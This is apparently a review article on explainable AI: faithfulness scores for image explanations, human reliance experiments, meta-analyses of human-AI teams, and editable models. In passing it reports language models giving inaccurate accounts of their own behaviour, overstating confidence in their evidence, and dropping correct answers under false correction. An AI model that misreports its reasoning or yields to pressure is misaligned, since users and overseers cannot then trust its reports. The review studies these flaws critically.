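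A label-based score can miss faults in an explanation. One antisemitic meme was explained as "offensive because it promotes negative stereotypes about people who are Muslim", which matches the classifier's label but names the wrong group. The explanation for another meme was only that it was offensive. A third explanation was incoherent, in a case where the classifier gave a probability of only 0.52 that a picture contradicted the caption "Dog chasing a squirrel".

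CAuSE's explanations usually resembled the sample explanations less than those of an explainer trained only to imitate the samples. The paper argues that this can be an advantage. When a classifier answered yes to "Is a storm going on?", CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white", which might reveal that the classifier relied on the lack of colour instead of the clouds. Running the classifier on a colour version of the photograph would test this hypothesis.

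### Readers who can't see the picture

A blind person who uses a phone to ask about a photograph can't check the explanation against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two scores alongside the explanation. One, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that are correct. To compute it, GPT-4o turns each detail into a yes/no question and answers it from the picture. The score doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

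Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. A program first hides any answer that the explanation states outright. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each possible answer:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

In one example, a model gave noon as the time of day in a photograph, but the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned shadows that suggested a high sun and a clock on a building, but not the time on the clock. Half of the visual details in the explanation were correct, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported noon with a probability of 0.98 and afternoon with 0.72, and gave almost no support to the other options, so contrastiveness was about 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. The product of the two scores was below 0.3, which was a useful warning because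 the explanation sounded convincing.

He and colleagues then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the pictures. Each version of the test had 30 participants and 100 questions per dataset. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct ones 5.3 points less often. These figures exclude "unsure" responses, so they don't show how often people felt able to decide.

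Participants did about as well when the same number was labeled as general "AI confidence", so they may have followed the number without thinking about what it measured. Written descriptions of which visual details had failed the check helped slightly more than the visual fidelity score alone, but participants were less accurate with written descriptions of contrastiveness than with the numerical score.

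Part of the improvement may come from giving readers a second model's view of the picture. The scores also worked less well on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. For GPT-4o, the product of the scores was lower on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset's strict marking, which counts some valid answers as wrong. They leave extensive testing with blind and low-vision people to future work, so it isn't yet clear how much the scores would help these intended users.

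### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten vision-language models only one of two inputs, so the picture was sometimes missing. Each model answered, stated whether its evidence was sufficient, and predicted what it would answer with both inputs. They then supplied the missing input and compared the new answer with the prediction.

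The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and openly available models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In the film task, they had to list a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture, and the driving task split the views from six cameras into two halves. The table gives the median results:

| Task | Models predicted a different answer | The answer actually changed |
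|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and available input. In the other two, no answers changed.

This gap somewhat overstates how limited the models' self-knowledge is, because they had to give one specific answer. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to keeping its current list of genres and at most 10% to any other list. Its best single guess is the current list, even though it assigns a 70% probability to the list changing.

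The statements about sufficient evidence avoid this problem, but they are also too optimistic. On the film task, when a model called its evidence insufficient, adding the missing input changed its answer 77.6% of the time. But the models had called the evidence insufficient for only 13.9% of the answers that changed (both figures are medians). On the mathematical tasks, it was reasonable to expect no change because the text and the picture contain the same information, but the models couldn't read both equally well.

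Part of the gap is due to the prompt, which included a sentence saying that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two models raised their predicted rate of change on the film task from 10% to 32%, still far below the actual rate.

Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with each one alone. By the models' accounts, neither input alone would have produced the same answer as both together for 14% of films. When the researchers removed the inputs one at a time, neither alone produced the same answer for 38% of films.

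The explanations looked better on the driving task, where they could be checked against a record of which cameras show the evidence for each answer. When a model attributed its answer to just one half of the cameras, it was the correct half 97% of the time. When its behaviour depended on just one half, it was the correct half 87% of the time. The models' explanations matched the recorded evidence better than their behaviour did, which makes the explanations plausible, but a developer who wants to know which camera a model relied on would still have to test its behaviour. The task had only 55 questions.

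### Dementia reports with missing tests

Missing inputs are common in medicine, where a scan may be expensive or a patient may refuse a spinal tap. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model always receives cognitive test results and demographic data, but an MRI scan, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid measurements or a genetic test may be missing. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid every combination of these four inputs, and then restored them to see how the predictions changed.

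To explain a prediction, a Shapley calculation first gives each kind of input a share of the credit, and a separate language model then turns these shares into a report for a doctor. Both steps can introduce errors.

If a patient has no PET scan, the program may fill in an average value. The model treats that value as a measurement, so the Shapley calculation can give it credit for the prediction. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. For example, if cognitive tests contribute 0.2 to a prediction, MRI contributes 0.1 and the filled-in PET value contributes 0.1, a quarter of the credit goes to a scan the patient never had. Across five ways of handling missing data, the average share of credit given to missing inputs was 12% to 23%, and it rose to between 28% and 45% when all four inputs were missing.

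Whether this credit is unfaithful, as Kamalov regards it, depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The invented value did influence the prediction, so the credit can accurately describe the computation, but it is false when the report presents it as a finding about the patient.

Four language models wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of these people. With a basic prompt, the three openly available models mentioned 48% of the missing inputs. When the prompt named the missing inputs, they mentioned 88%, and cited missing tests as evidence about a twentieth as often. But this prompt also led small models to sometimes report a test as missing when it wasn't. This never happened with a template that had a separate field for missing tests, because the model could write "none" there.

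A doctor might most want to know whether ordering the missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted the prediction as changed if the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. Of the open models' claims, 71% were that the test would change the prediction, but it did so in only 26% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite bias, and 76% of its claims were that the test would make no difference. Without checking, 27% to 41% of the open models' claims were correct, depending on the prompt.

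Kamalov then added a program that checked each claim and sent errors back to the language model for correction. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. But the program checked these claims by restoring the hidden test result, which a clinic wouldn't have. The high score therefore shows that Claude can correct a claim after being told it is wrong, but not that it can tell a doctor which test to order.

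The 69% is also unimpressive next to a simple baseline. Across all the open models' claims, always answering that the missing test would make no difference would have been right about 74% of the time.

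## What happens when people decide with different explanation formats

A doctor can read an accurate explanation of a model's prediction and still make a worse decision than she would have made without it, so researchers also run experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help. In the usual design, a participant answers a question, sees the model's advice with or without an explanation, and answers again.

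### Measures of reliance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways a person and a model can succeed as a team. Human augmentation means the person does better with the model than without it. Synergy means the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation may be enough where the law requires a person to decide, but elsewhere a team without synergy has no advantage over its stronger member working alone.

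Suppose a loan officer would get six of ten applications right by herself. A model gets seven right. Here is what she does with its advice, first without an explanation and then with one:

| Application | Model's advice | Officer without explanation | Officer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | follows | follows |
| 6 | right | rejects | follows |
| 7 | right | rejects | rejects |
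| 8 | wrong | rejects | follows |
| 9 | wrong | rejects | rejects |
| 10 | wrong | follows | follows |

The explanation persuades her to follow the advice on applications 6 and 8. It helps her on the first and misleads her on the second, so she is no more accurate than before:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
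| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Errors corrected | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An experimenter who recorded only agreement would report a success. The officer does show augmentation, because she gets seven right compared with six on her own, but she also showed it without the explanation. There is no synergy, because the model alone also gets seven right.

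The last row matters more when a question has several possible answers. Someone can then reject wrong advice and choose a different wrong answer, so avoiding over-reliance doesn't always lead to the right answer.

For yes/no decisions, the measures combine into one formula. If p is the share of advice that is right, u the rate of under-reliance and o the rate of over-reliance, then

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

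If a format lowered over-reliance by 20 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 5, people's accuracy would rise by 3.3 points with a model that is right two thirds of the time, but fall by 2.5 points with one that is right 90% of the time. Experimenters often include many wrong model answers to measure over-reliance, so a format that does well in such a test may reduce accuracy when people use a better model.

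The counts in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) show these effects in real data. In the study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion.

| Change in the person's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right to wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong to right | 200 | 19 |
| Stayed wrong | 281 | 264 |

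When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer 46% of the time. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, because the AI was usually right and would have scored 77.5% alone. The experiment also compared text with visual explanations, but the results are hard to use. According to the abstract, text improved accuracy, while the results section lists visual explanations both among the formats that improved it and among those that didn't.

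Researchers usually measure workload and satisfaction with rating scales. These ratings matter because people may stop using an explanation that tires them, but they can also make worse decisions with the format they rate better.

### The same reasoning as a graph or as text

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's reasoning is more useful as a graph or as text. Their software draws an argument map, in which each box represents a statement and lines show which statements support or oppose others. To keep the map readable, each box displays only a short phrase. Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence, and they can collapse whole branches. The text version presents the same full sentences under headings and bullet points.

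The 204 participants each saw one format and one kind of puzzle. The verbal puzzles asked, for example, when someone could have gone to the park, given a list of the day's activities. The visual puzzles were Raven's matrices, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and pick the missing piece. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the model's reasoning, and then answered again. On five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

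The table shows the graph results minus the text results. Appropriate trust is the share of all questions on which people accepted correct reasoning or rejected incorrect reasoning. A dash means the difference wasn't significant.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust (wrong reasoning followed) | −14.4 points | – |
| Under-trust (right reasoning rejected) | – | +18.6 points |
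| Errors corrected | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Appropriate trust | – | −16.5 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Workload rating | +0.53 | +0.94 |

With verbal puzzles, the graph helped people resist wrong reasoning, but they liked it less and found it harder to use. With visual puzzles, they made worse decisions with the graph but rated it as more satisfying, engaging and helpful. The graph felt like more work with both kinds of puzzle.

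The verbal benefit came from the hard questions, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and the share of errors people corrected rose by 18.2 points. Each person saw four hard questions with wrong reasoning, so on average they followed about 0.8 fewer wrong answers. Wang and colleagues report no benefit on easy questions, but each person saw only one easy question with wrong reasoning, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

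Wang and colleagues summarise the result for verbal explanations as better trust calibration. That fits how people handled wrong reasoning, but appropriate trust did not rise significantly, even on hard questions, where the increase was 5.7 points (p = 0.064).

### Why the effect reversed

The paper's explanation is that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. A verbal puzzle consists of statements that follow from one another. Each box in the diagram contains one step of reasoning, so a reader can compare it with the puzzle and find where the reasoning goes wrong. A visual puzzle consists of shapes, so a reader has to translate each box back into shapes while keeping the whole grid in mind. Several participants, including some who had seen only the text version, asked for highlights on the pictures.

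Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding the visual puzzles. They cite the average time people spent per question, which was 28.2 seconds with the graph and 36.7 with the text, although people rated the graph as more work. This second idea fits the results less well. A false sense of understanding should make people accept bad reasoning, but over-trust didn't change significantly. Instead, people rejected almost two more of the ten correct explanations they saw, as one would expect if they couldn't check the boxes against the picture.

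Hidden text may also account for some of the time saved on visual puzzles. The two versions contained the same sentences, but someone who read only the short phrases in the graph received less information than someone who read the text.

Participants also rated how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. For those with higher scores, the graph reduced over-trust more but increased under-trust more. Its net effect on appropriate trust did not depend significantly on this trait. So the graph may have made these people more sceptical in general, without making them better at telling good reasoning from bad.

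The researchers had expected graphs to help less with visual puzzles, but not to do harm, so their explanation for the reversal still needs to be tested separately. They stress that they tried only one kind of graph. A format that marks the relevant shapes in the picture might do much better. The puzzles also had definite answers and clear steps, unlike many decisions at work. Every participant saw some form of reasoning, so comparing the formats can't show whether either was better than none.

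### A story beside a causal graph

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) kept the graph the same and changed the text beside it. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, takes a causal graph and a list of facts about it, and turns the facts into either a direct account, which names the variables and describes how they affect one another, or a story about an invented character with a practical goal. The software uses rules to check that both versions have the same numbers and causal directions.

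In the first study, 240 people answered six questions about private tutoring and monetary policy. Half read direct text and half read stories, and everyone saw the same graphs. Accuracy was 87.9% with direct text and 91.5% with stories.

The paper reports the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of a right answer were higher with the story.

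| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.55 | 0.34 to 7.10 | 0.572 |
| Secondary | 1.89 | 1.02 to 3.48 | 0.042 |

The primary analysis estimates the effect for a given person, allowing for differences in ability. Its interval is so wide that the story could have done anything from cutting the odds to a third to multiplying them by seven. The secondary analysis estimates the average effect across the population, and its interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. A third analysis, of people's total scores, found no significant difference (p = 0.211).

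This is weak evidence for stories, mainly because the questions were too easy. More than three quarters of the participants got all six right, so the comparison depends on mistakes by only 56 people. Deng and colleagues call the effect positive but modest, though the data are also compatible with no effect.

The story seemed most useful for two questions about holding an intermediate variable fixed. For example, tutoring may raise test scores partly by changing how much pupils study on their own, so comparing only pupils who study equally long misses that part of tutoring's effect. Accuracy on these two questions was 9.1 points higher with the story in the secondary analysis, but the difference was again not significant in the primary analysis. A story may help people remember the chain from tutoring to studying to scores, but two questions are too few to establish this.

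People who read the story felt more present in the situation (an average rating of 5.77 out of 7, compared with 5.22), but they didn't trust the model more.

### Moving between graph and text

The second CoNS-Explorer study shows more about how people use several formats together. Another 24 people worked on six tasks about education, rice farming and supply chains, and could switch between the graph, the direct text and the story at any time. They changed a value in the graph, watched how the other values changed, and explained their choices in an interview.

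All 24 participants used the graph or its changing values to work out what was connected to what. They often turned to text when they couldn't answer a specific question from the graph. One participant couldn't tell whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease and looked it up in the direct text. Another didn't know why a larger leaf area would make rice plants fall over until they read the story. 20 people used the direct text to check details, and 23 used the story or said it was useful for understanding a situation or mechanism.

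Several participants then went back to compare what they had read with the graph, the other text or their own experience. Participants also avoided reading more than they needed. Some searched the direct text for a variable's name or read only its last paragraph. Length, repetition or technical language put off 22 people, and seven found the characters and plot distracting.

These findings suggest that a graph with short text available on demand would suit many people better than any single format. But some participants may have switched because of how this particular graph was drawn. A plus or minus sign on each arrow would have answered the first participant's question without any text. The study also doesn't show that people who switched made better decisions, and all participants did the tasks in the same order.

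### Rules, examples and feature scores

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues found similar results in 2021 when they compared rules with examples in a system that advises people on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. But both formats seemed to persuade people to follow its advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

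In 2024, Simon Delarue and colleagues compared graphs with feature-importance scores as explanations for recommendations. According to Wang and colleagues, people found the graphs more usable and intuitive, but when tested, they sometimes understood better with text. Ratings alone would have favoured the graphs, as they did for the visual puzzles.

### What the meta-analyses found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

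The same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

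Both analyses found augmentation without synergy. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as one experiment in the 2024 analysis illustrates:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining people with AI produced synergy when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

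The 2024 paper found that explanations made no significant difference to either outcome, and it recommended that researchers give them less attention. The evidence doesn't fully support that advice, because an average over all formats and tasks can be close to zero even if some explanations help and others harm. The graph, for example, helped with one kind of puzzle and did harm with the other.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues present this as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Even if the explanations caused the larger gains, they may only have made people follow the AI more often. The AI usually performed better than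 people in decision tasks, so people could have improved by agreeing with it blindly.

AI agents carried out the search, selection and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions in the first round of selection and 83% in the second. These checks are small for a dataset of 1,955 results. The comparison with whichever performed better alone, people or AI, uses only 171 of those results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

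### Learning from outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a different reason why explanations seemed to make no difference in 2024. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so people had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten of the 74 papers they reanalysed included conditions with this feedback.

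| Explanations and feedback | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Teams with explanations clearly did worse than their better member when they received no feedback, while with feedback the estimated difference is positive but its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, other differences between the studies could explain these results.

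Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### The dispute over over-reliance

Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance or increase it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports that explanations by analogy and explanations in a chat interface may create an illusion of understanding, which can lead to over-reliance.

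Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this by asking people to solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the way out. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when more money was at stake.

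Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued from the research that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever format the explanation takes. Anyone can trace a suggested route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. But even if the rule "no clean record and no guarantor, so refused" is perfectly faithful to the model, it doesn't show a loan officer whether Ana would have repaid the loan.

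The earlier findings of increased acceptance are compatible with this view if the explanations in those studies were hard to check against the task. The puzzle experiment supports this view because the graph reduced over-trust on hard verbal puzzles, where readers could compare each step with the question, but made decisions worse on visual puzzles, where they couldn't easily do so.

The idea that checking has to be easy fits that experiment less well. On verbal puzzles, people rated the graph as more work than text and spent about as long with it, yet they followed fewer wrong answers. The graph may have made errors easier to find without making the task feel easier. If so, workload ratings are a poor measure of how hard it is to check an answer.

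Berger's results suggest that explanations could also help people who can't verify an individual answer. They might still learn from feedback that the AI is unreliable for a certain kind of case, and an explanation could help them recognise such cases. If so, Fok and Weld's condition is too strict for people who use the same system for a long time. Testing this would require an experiment that varies feedback and ease of checking separately, while keeping the task and the AI's advice the same.

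## Explanations that people can edit to change the model

In most of the experiments on decisions, people could only accept or reject a model's advice. Someone who spotted a bad reason in an explanation couldn't remove it from the model. Editing the explanation can remove it if the person can write in the explanation's format, a program can translate the edit into a change in the model, and someone can check the result. A sentence such as "refused because the record is not clean" is easy to edit but hard to translate. If a loan officer crosses out the reason, a program has to work out which model parameters to change and by how much. A rule is easier to translate because it gives a definite decision for every applicant it covers.

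### From a tree to a network and back

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, describe CoExplain, a program in which a neural network makes the decisions and people edit it in the form of a decision tree. CoExplain first fits a surrogate tree to the network's decisions. When someone edits the tree or writes a new one, the program turns it into a network:

1. Each question becomes a pair of units in the first layer. For "income at least 60?", one unit is 1 if the answer is yes, and the other is 1 if it is no.
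2. Each route through the tree becomes a unit in the next layer. If the route depends on two answers p and q, the unit computes max(0, p + q − 1).
3. Routes to the same decision feed a single output, which adds them up and stops at 1.

Suppose a user wants to approve anyone who earns at least 60 and has savings of at least 15, in thousands. An applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 20 gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network approves. With savings of 10, the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and this rule doesn't approve the applicant. Training needs smooth functions, so CoExplain replaces the sharp step at each threshold with a curve, which gives an applicant close to a threshold a value between 0 and 1.

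The user can then ask CoExplain to improve the rule using data. The cautious option trains only the thresholds, so "at least 60" might become "at least 57", and the user can lock any threshold that should stay as it is. The bolder option trains the whole network, including some spare units, and can add, remove or rearrange questions. It minimises

L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology

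The first term measures errors on the data. The second measures disagreement with the decisions of the user's tree, and the third is based on edit distance, the number of nodes someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. CoExplain then fits a tree to the retrained network and shows it beside the user's version. The user can accept all or part of the new tree.

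### Reading, writing and assisted editing

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues asked 14 students to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The students could see a more accurate guideline rule, but most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". They also had trouble choosing thresholds, so CoExplain can adjust thresholds separately.

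In the main study, 43 people from a university worked on the same three tasks. One group could only read the model's tree, another edited rules by hand, and a third used CoExplain. Everyone first saw a guideline rule. The researchers had trained the read-only model on a different part of the data so that it would conflict with the guideline. Participants then predicted the decisions of their group's model, or of the model they had edited, on 20 cases per task.

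| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions predicted correctly, tree hidden (range over tasks) | 60.5–66.6% | 80.6–89.2% | 80.6–84.4% |
| Decisions predicted correctly, tree in view | 61.9–77.1% | 87.5–92.8% | 87.6–93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the read-only model's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
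| Edit distance from the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Number of edits | – | 14 | 9 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The top two rows exaggerate how much editing helps people understand a model. Editors predicted a model built from their own rules, while readers predicted one designed to disagree with the guideline they had just seen. Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' advantage to the generation effect, in which people learn material better when they produce it themselves. To test this, they would need another group that reads a model that already follows the guideline, without editing it.

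Whether editing improved the model depends on who the model will be used for. Manual editing lowered accuracy by 19 points on one kind of data, and the loss was about half as large with CoExplain. On the other kind, both editing groups had better models than the people who only read the explanations, although the overall effect of the interface was not statistically significant.

CoExplain clearly saved effort. In a simulation on the heart task, retraining the model on labelled cases took 148 labels to match CoExplain's results, and a person would need about 16 minutes to label that many. But the participants had started with the guideline rule, which already contained the knowledge that the retrained model had to learn from the labels. The trees were also small, with at most four levels, and Chen and colleagues leave open how people could edit a much larger model.

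### Correcting a concept

A rule about an X-ray needs named concepts because an image, unlike a table, has no labelled columns such as income or savings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to predict such concepts and then compute its answer from them alone. For knee X-rays, the network predicts ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. A doctor can overwrite any predicted concept and see the new answer.

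Suppose the second stage computes

severity = 0.2 + 1.6 × narrowing + 1.0 × spur

and the first stage gives narrowing a value of 0.3 and the spur 0.9. The severity is 0.2 + 0.48 + 0.9 = 1.58. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.68. This corrects a single decision. The network's parameters stay the same, so it may misread a similar flaw in the next X-ray unless someone retrains it.

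Training requires concept labels for every example. The two stages can learn separately, or together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. On the knee X-rays, concept models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best concept model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. However, a program made these corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. With a small λ, which gives the concepts little weight in training, the same corrections made the answers slightly worse.

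### Doctors and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people correct a model's concepts in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first study, twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as showing melanoma or a harmless growth. In the second, 104 lay people played Blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Half of the players could edit the model's concepts, such as the total of their hand.

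Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to concepts, but only 14 of these altered the model's suggested diagnosis. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. Among the Blackjack players, seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

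People's changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers mostly stayed as good as before or got worse. The exception was a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts to reach a decision. This is plausible, since a player might follow a different strategy from the guide used in training. But they classified about two thirds of the changes in the Blackjack study as something other than simple corrections of errors. Many players were probably trying out values to see what the model would do, so the accuracy of the resulting answers is a poor measure of their corrections.

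The effect on trust is also unclear. When doctors edited no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. When they edited concepts, they agreed with its first suggestion 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps people avoid trusting the model too much. However, the doctors chose when to edit and may have done so mainly when the model looked wrong. In the Blackjack study, by contrast, people agreed with the model more often when they edited.

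### Training on corrected explanations

A correction can have a lasting effect if it becomes part of the model's training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the features that should not influence a decision. Their explanation of a decision is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Training then minimises

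L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class for example n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only the gradients of marked features are penalised. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. If a marked pixel has a gradient of 0.3 and an unmarked one has a gradient of 2, the second term is 0.3²λ₁ = 0.09λ₁, because the unmarked pixel adds nothing.

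Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 96% on test images without squares and 55% on those with misleading ones. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to about the level of a network trained on images without squares.

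If nobody knows which features to mark, the method can train a series of models, each with a penalty on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then picks the model that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits, the second model no longer relied on the squares.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turns corrections into extra training examples, which works for any type of model. Its program, CAIPI, picks an example, predicts its label and shows which parts mattered most to the prediction. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the irrelevant parts. CAIPI then adds copies of the example with random values in those parts and the same label. On pictures of clothing with similar misleading squares, accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per image. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved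 with the gradient penalty.

The type of model also matters. In one test, two different rules fitted all the training examples, and corrections were meant to steer the model towards one of them. The corrections worked on a classifier designed to use few features but had little effect on one that spread its weights over many. In all these tests, a program that never made mistakes supplied the corrections. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that a newer way of training on given reasons gave better results than gradient penalties on three datasets with misleading features.

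### Corrections in ordinary language

People would often rather say what is wrong than edit a tree or mark pixels. Chen and colleagues sketch a method in which a language model takes the current rules and generates edits that match the user's request. The user can then inspect the edited tree before CoExplain turns it into a network. They have demonstrated this method but not tested it with users.

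When someone corrects a language model directly, no such intermediate step shows what the correction changed. The model may change its answer just because it was told the answer was wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that was told its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, but accuracy was still 3 to 9 percentage points lower than after a neutral request to review the answer. A correction that explains the mistake, instead of only saying that the answer is wrong, might work better.

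More detailed feedback doesn't always help either. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a large model either used a person's feedback to write a new response or wrote one from scratch. A reward model scored the responses written from scratch higher. This is weak evidence that the feedback was useless, since a reward model's scores may not reflect what the person wanted.

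Correcting a model in conversation or editing a description of its activations also leaves its parameters unchanged. To make the corrections last, a developer has to train the model on them, and some researchers now do this with feedback that users give spontaneously.

### Information that leaks through concepts

Concept models can fail because a concept's value carries more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a network learns to give bone spurs a value of 0.7 in mild cases and 0.9 in severe ones, and its second stage reports severe arthritis when the value is above 0.8. A doctor would read both values as "spur present". If the doctor confirms the spur in a mild case by setting its value to 1, the correction is accurate, but it erases the information about severity and changes the network's answer from mild to severe.

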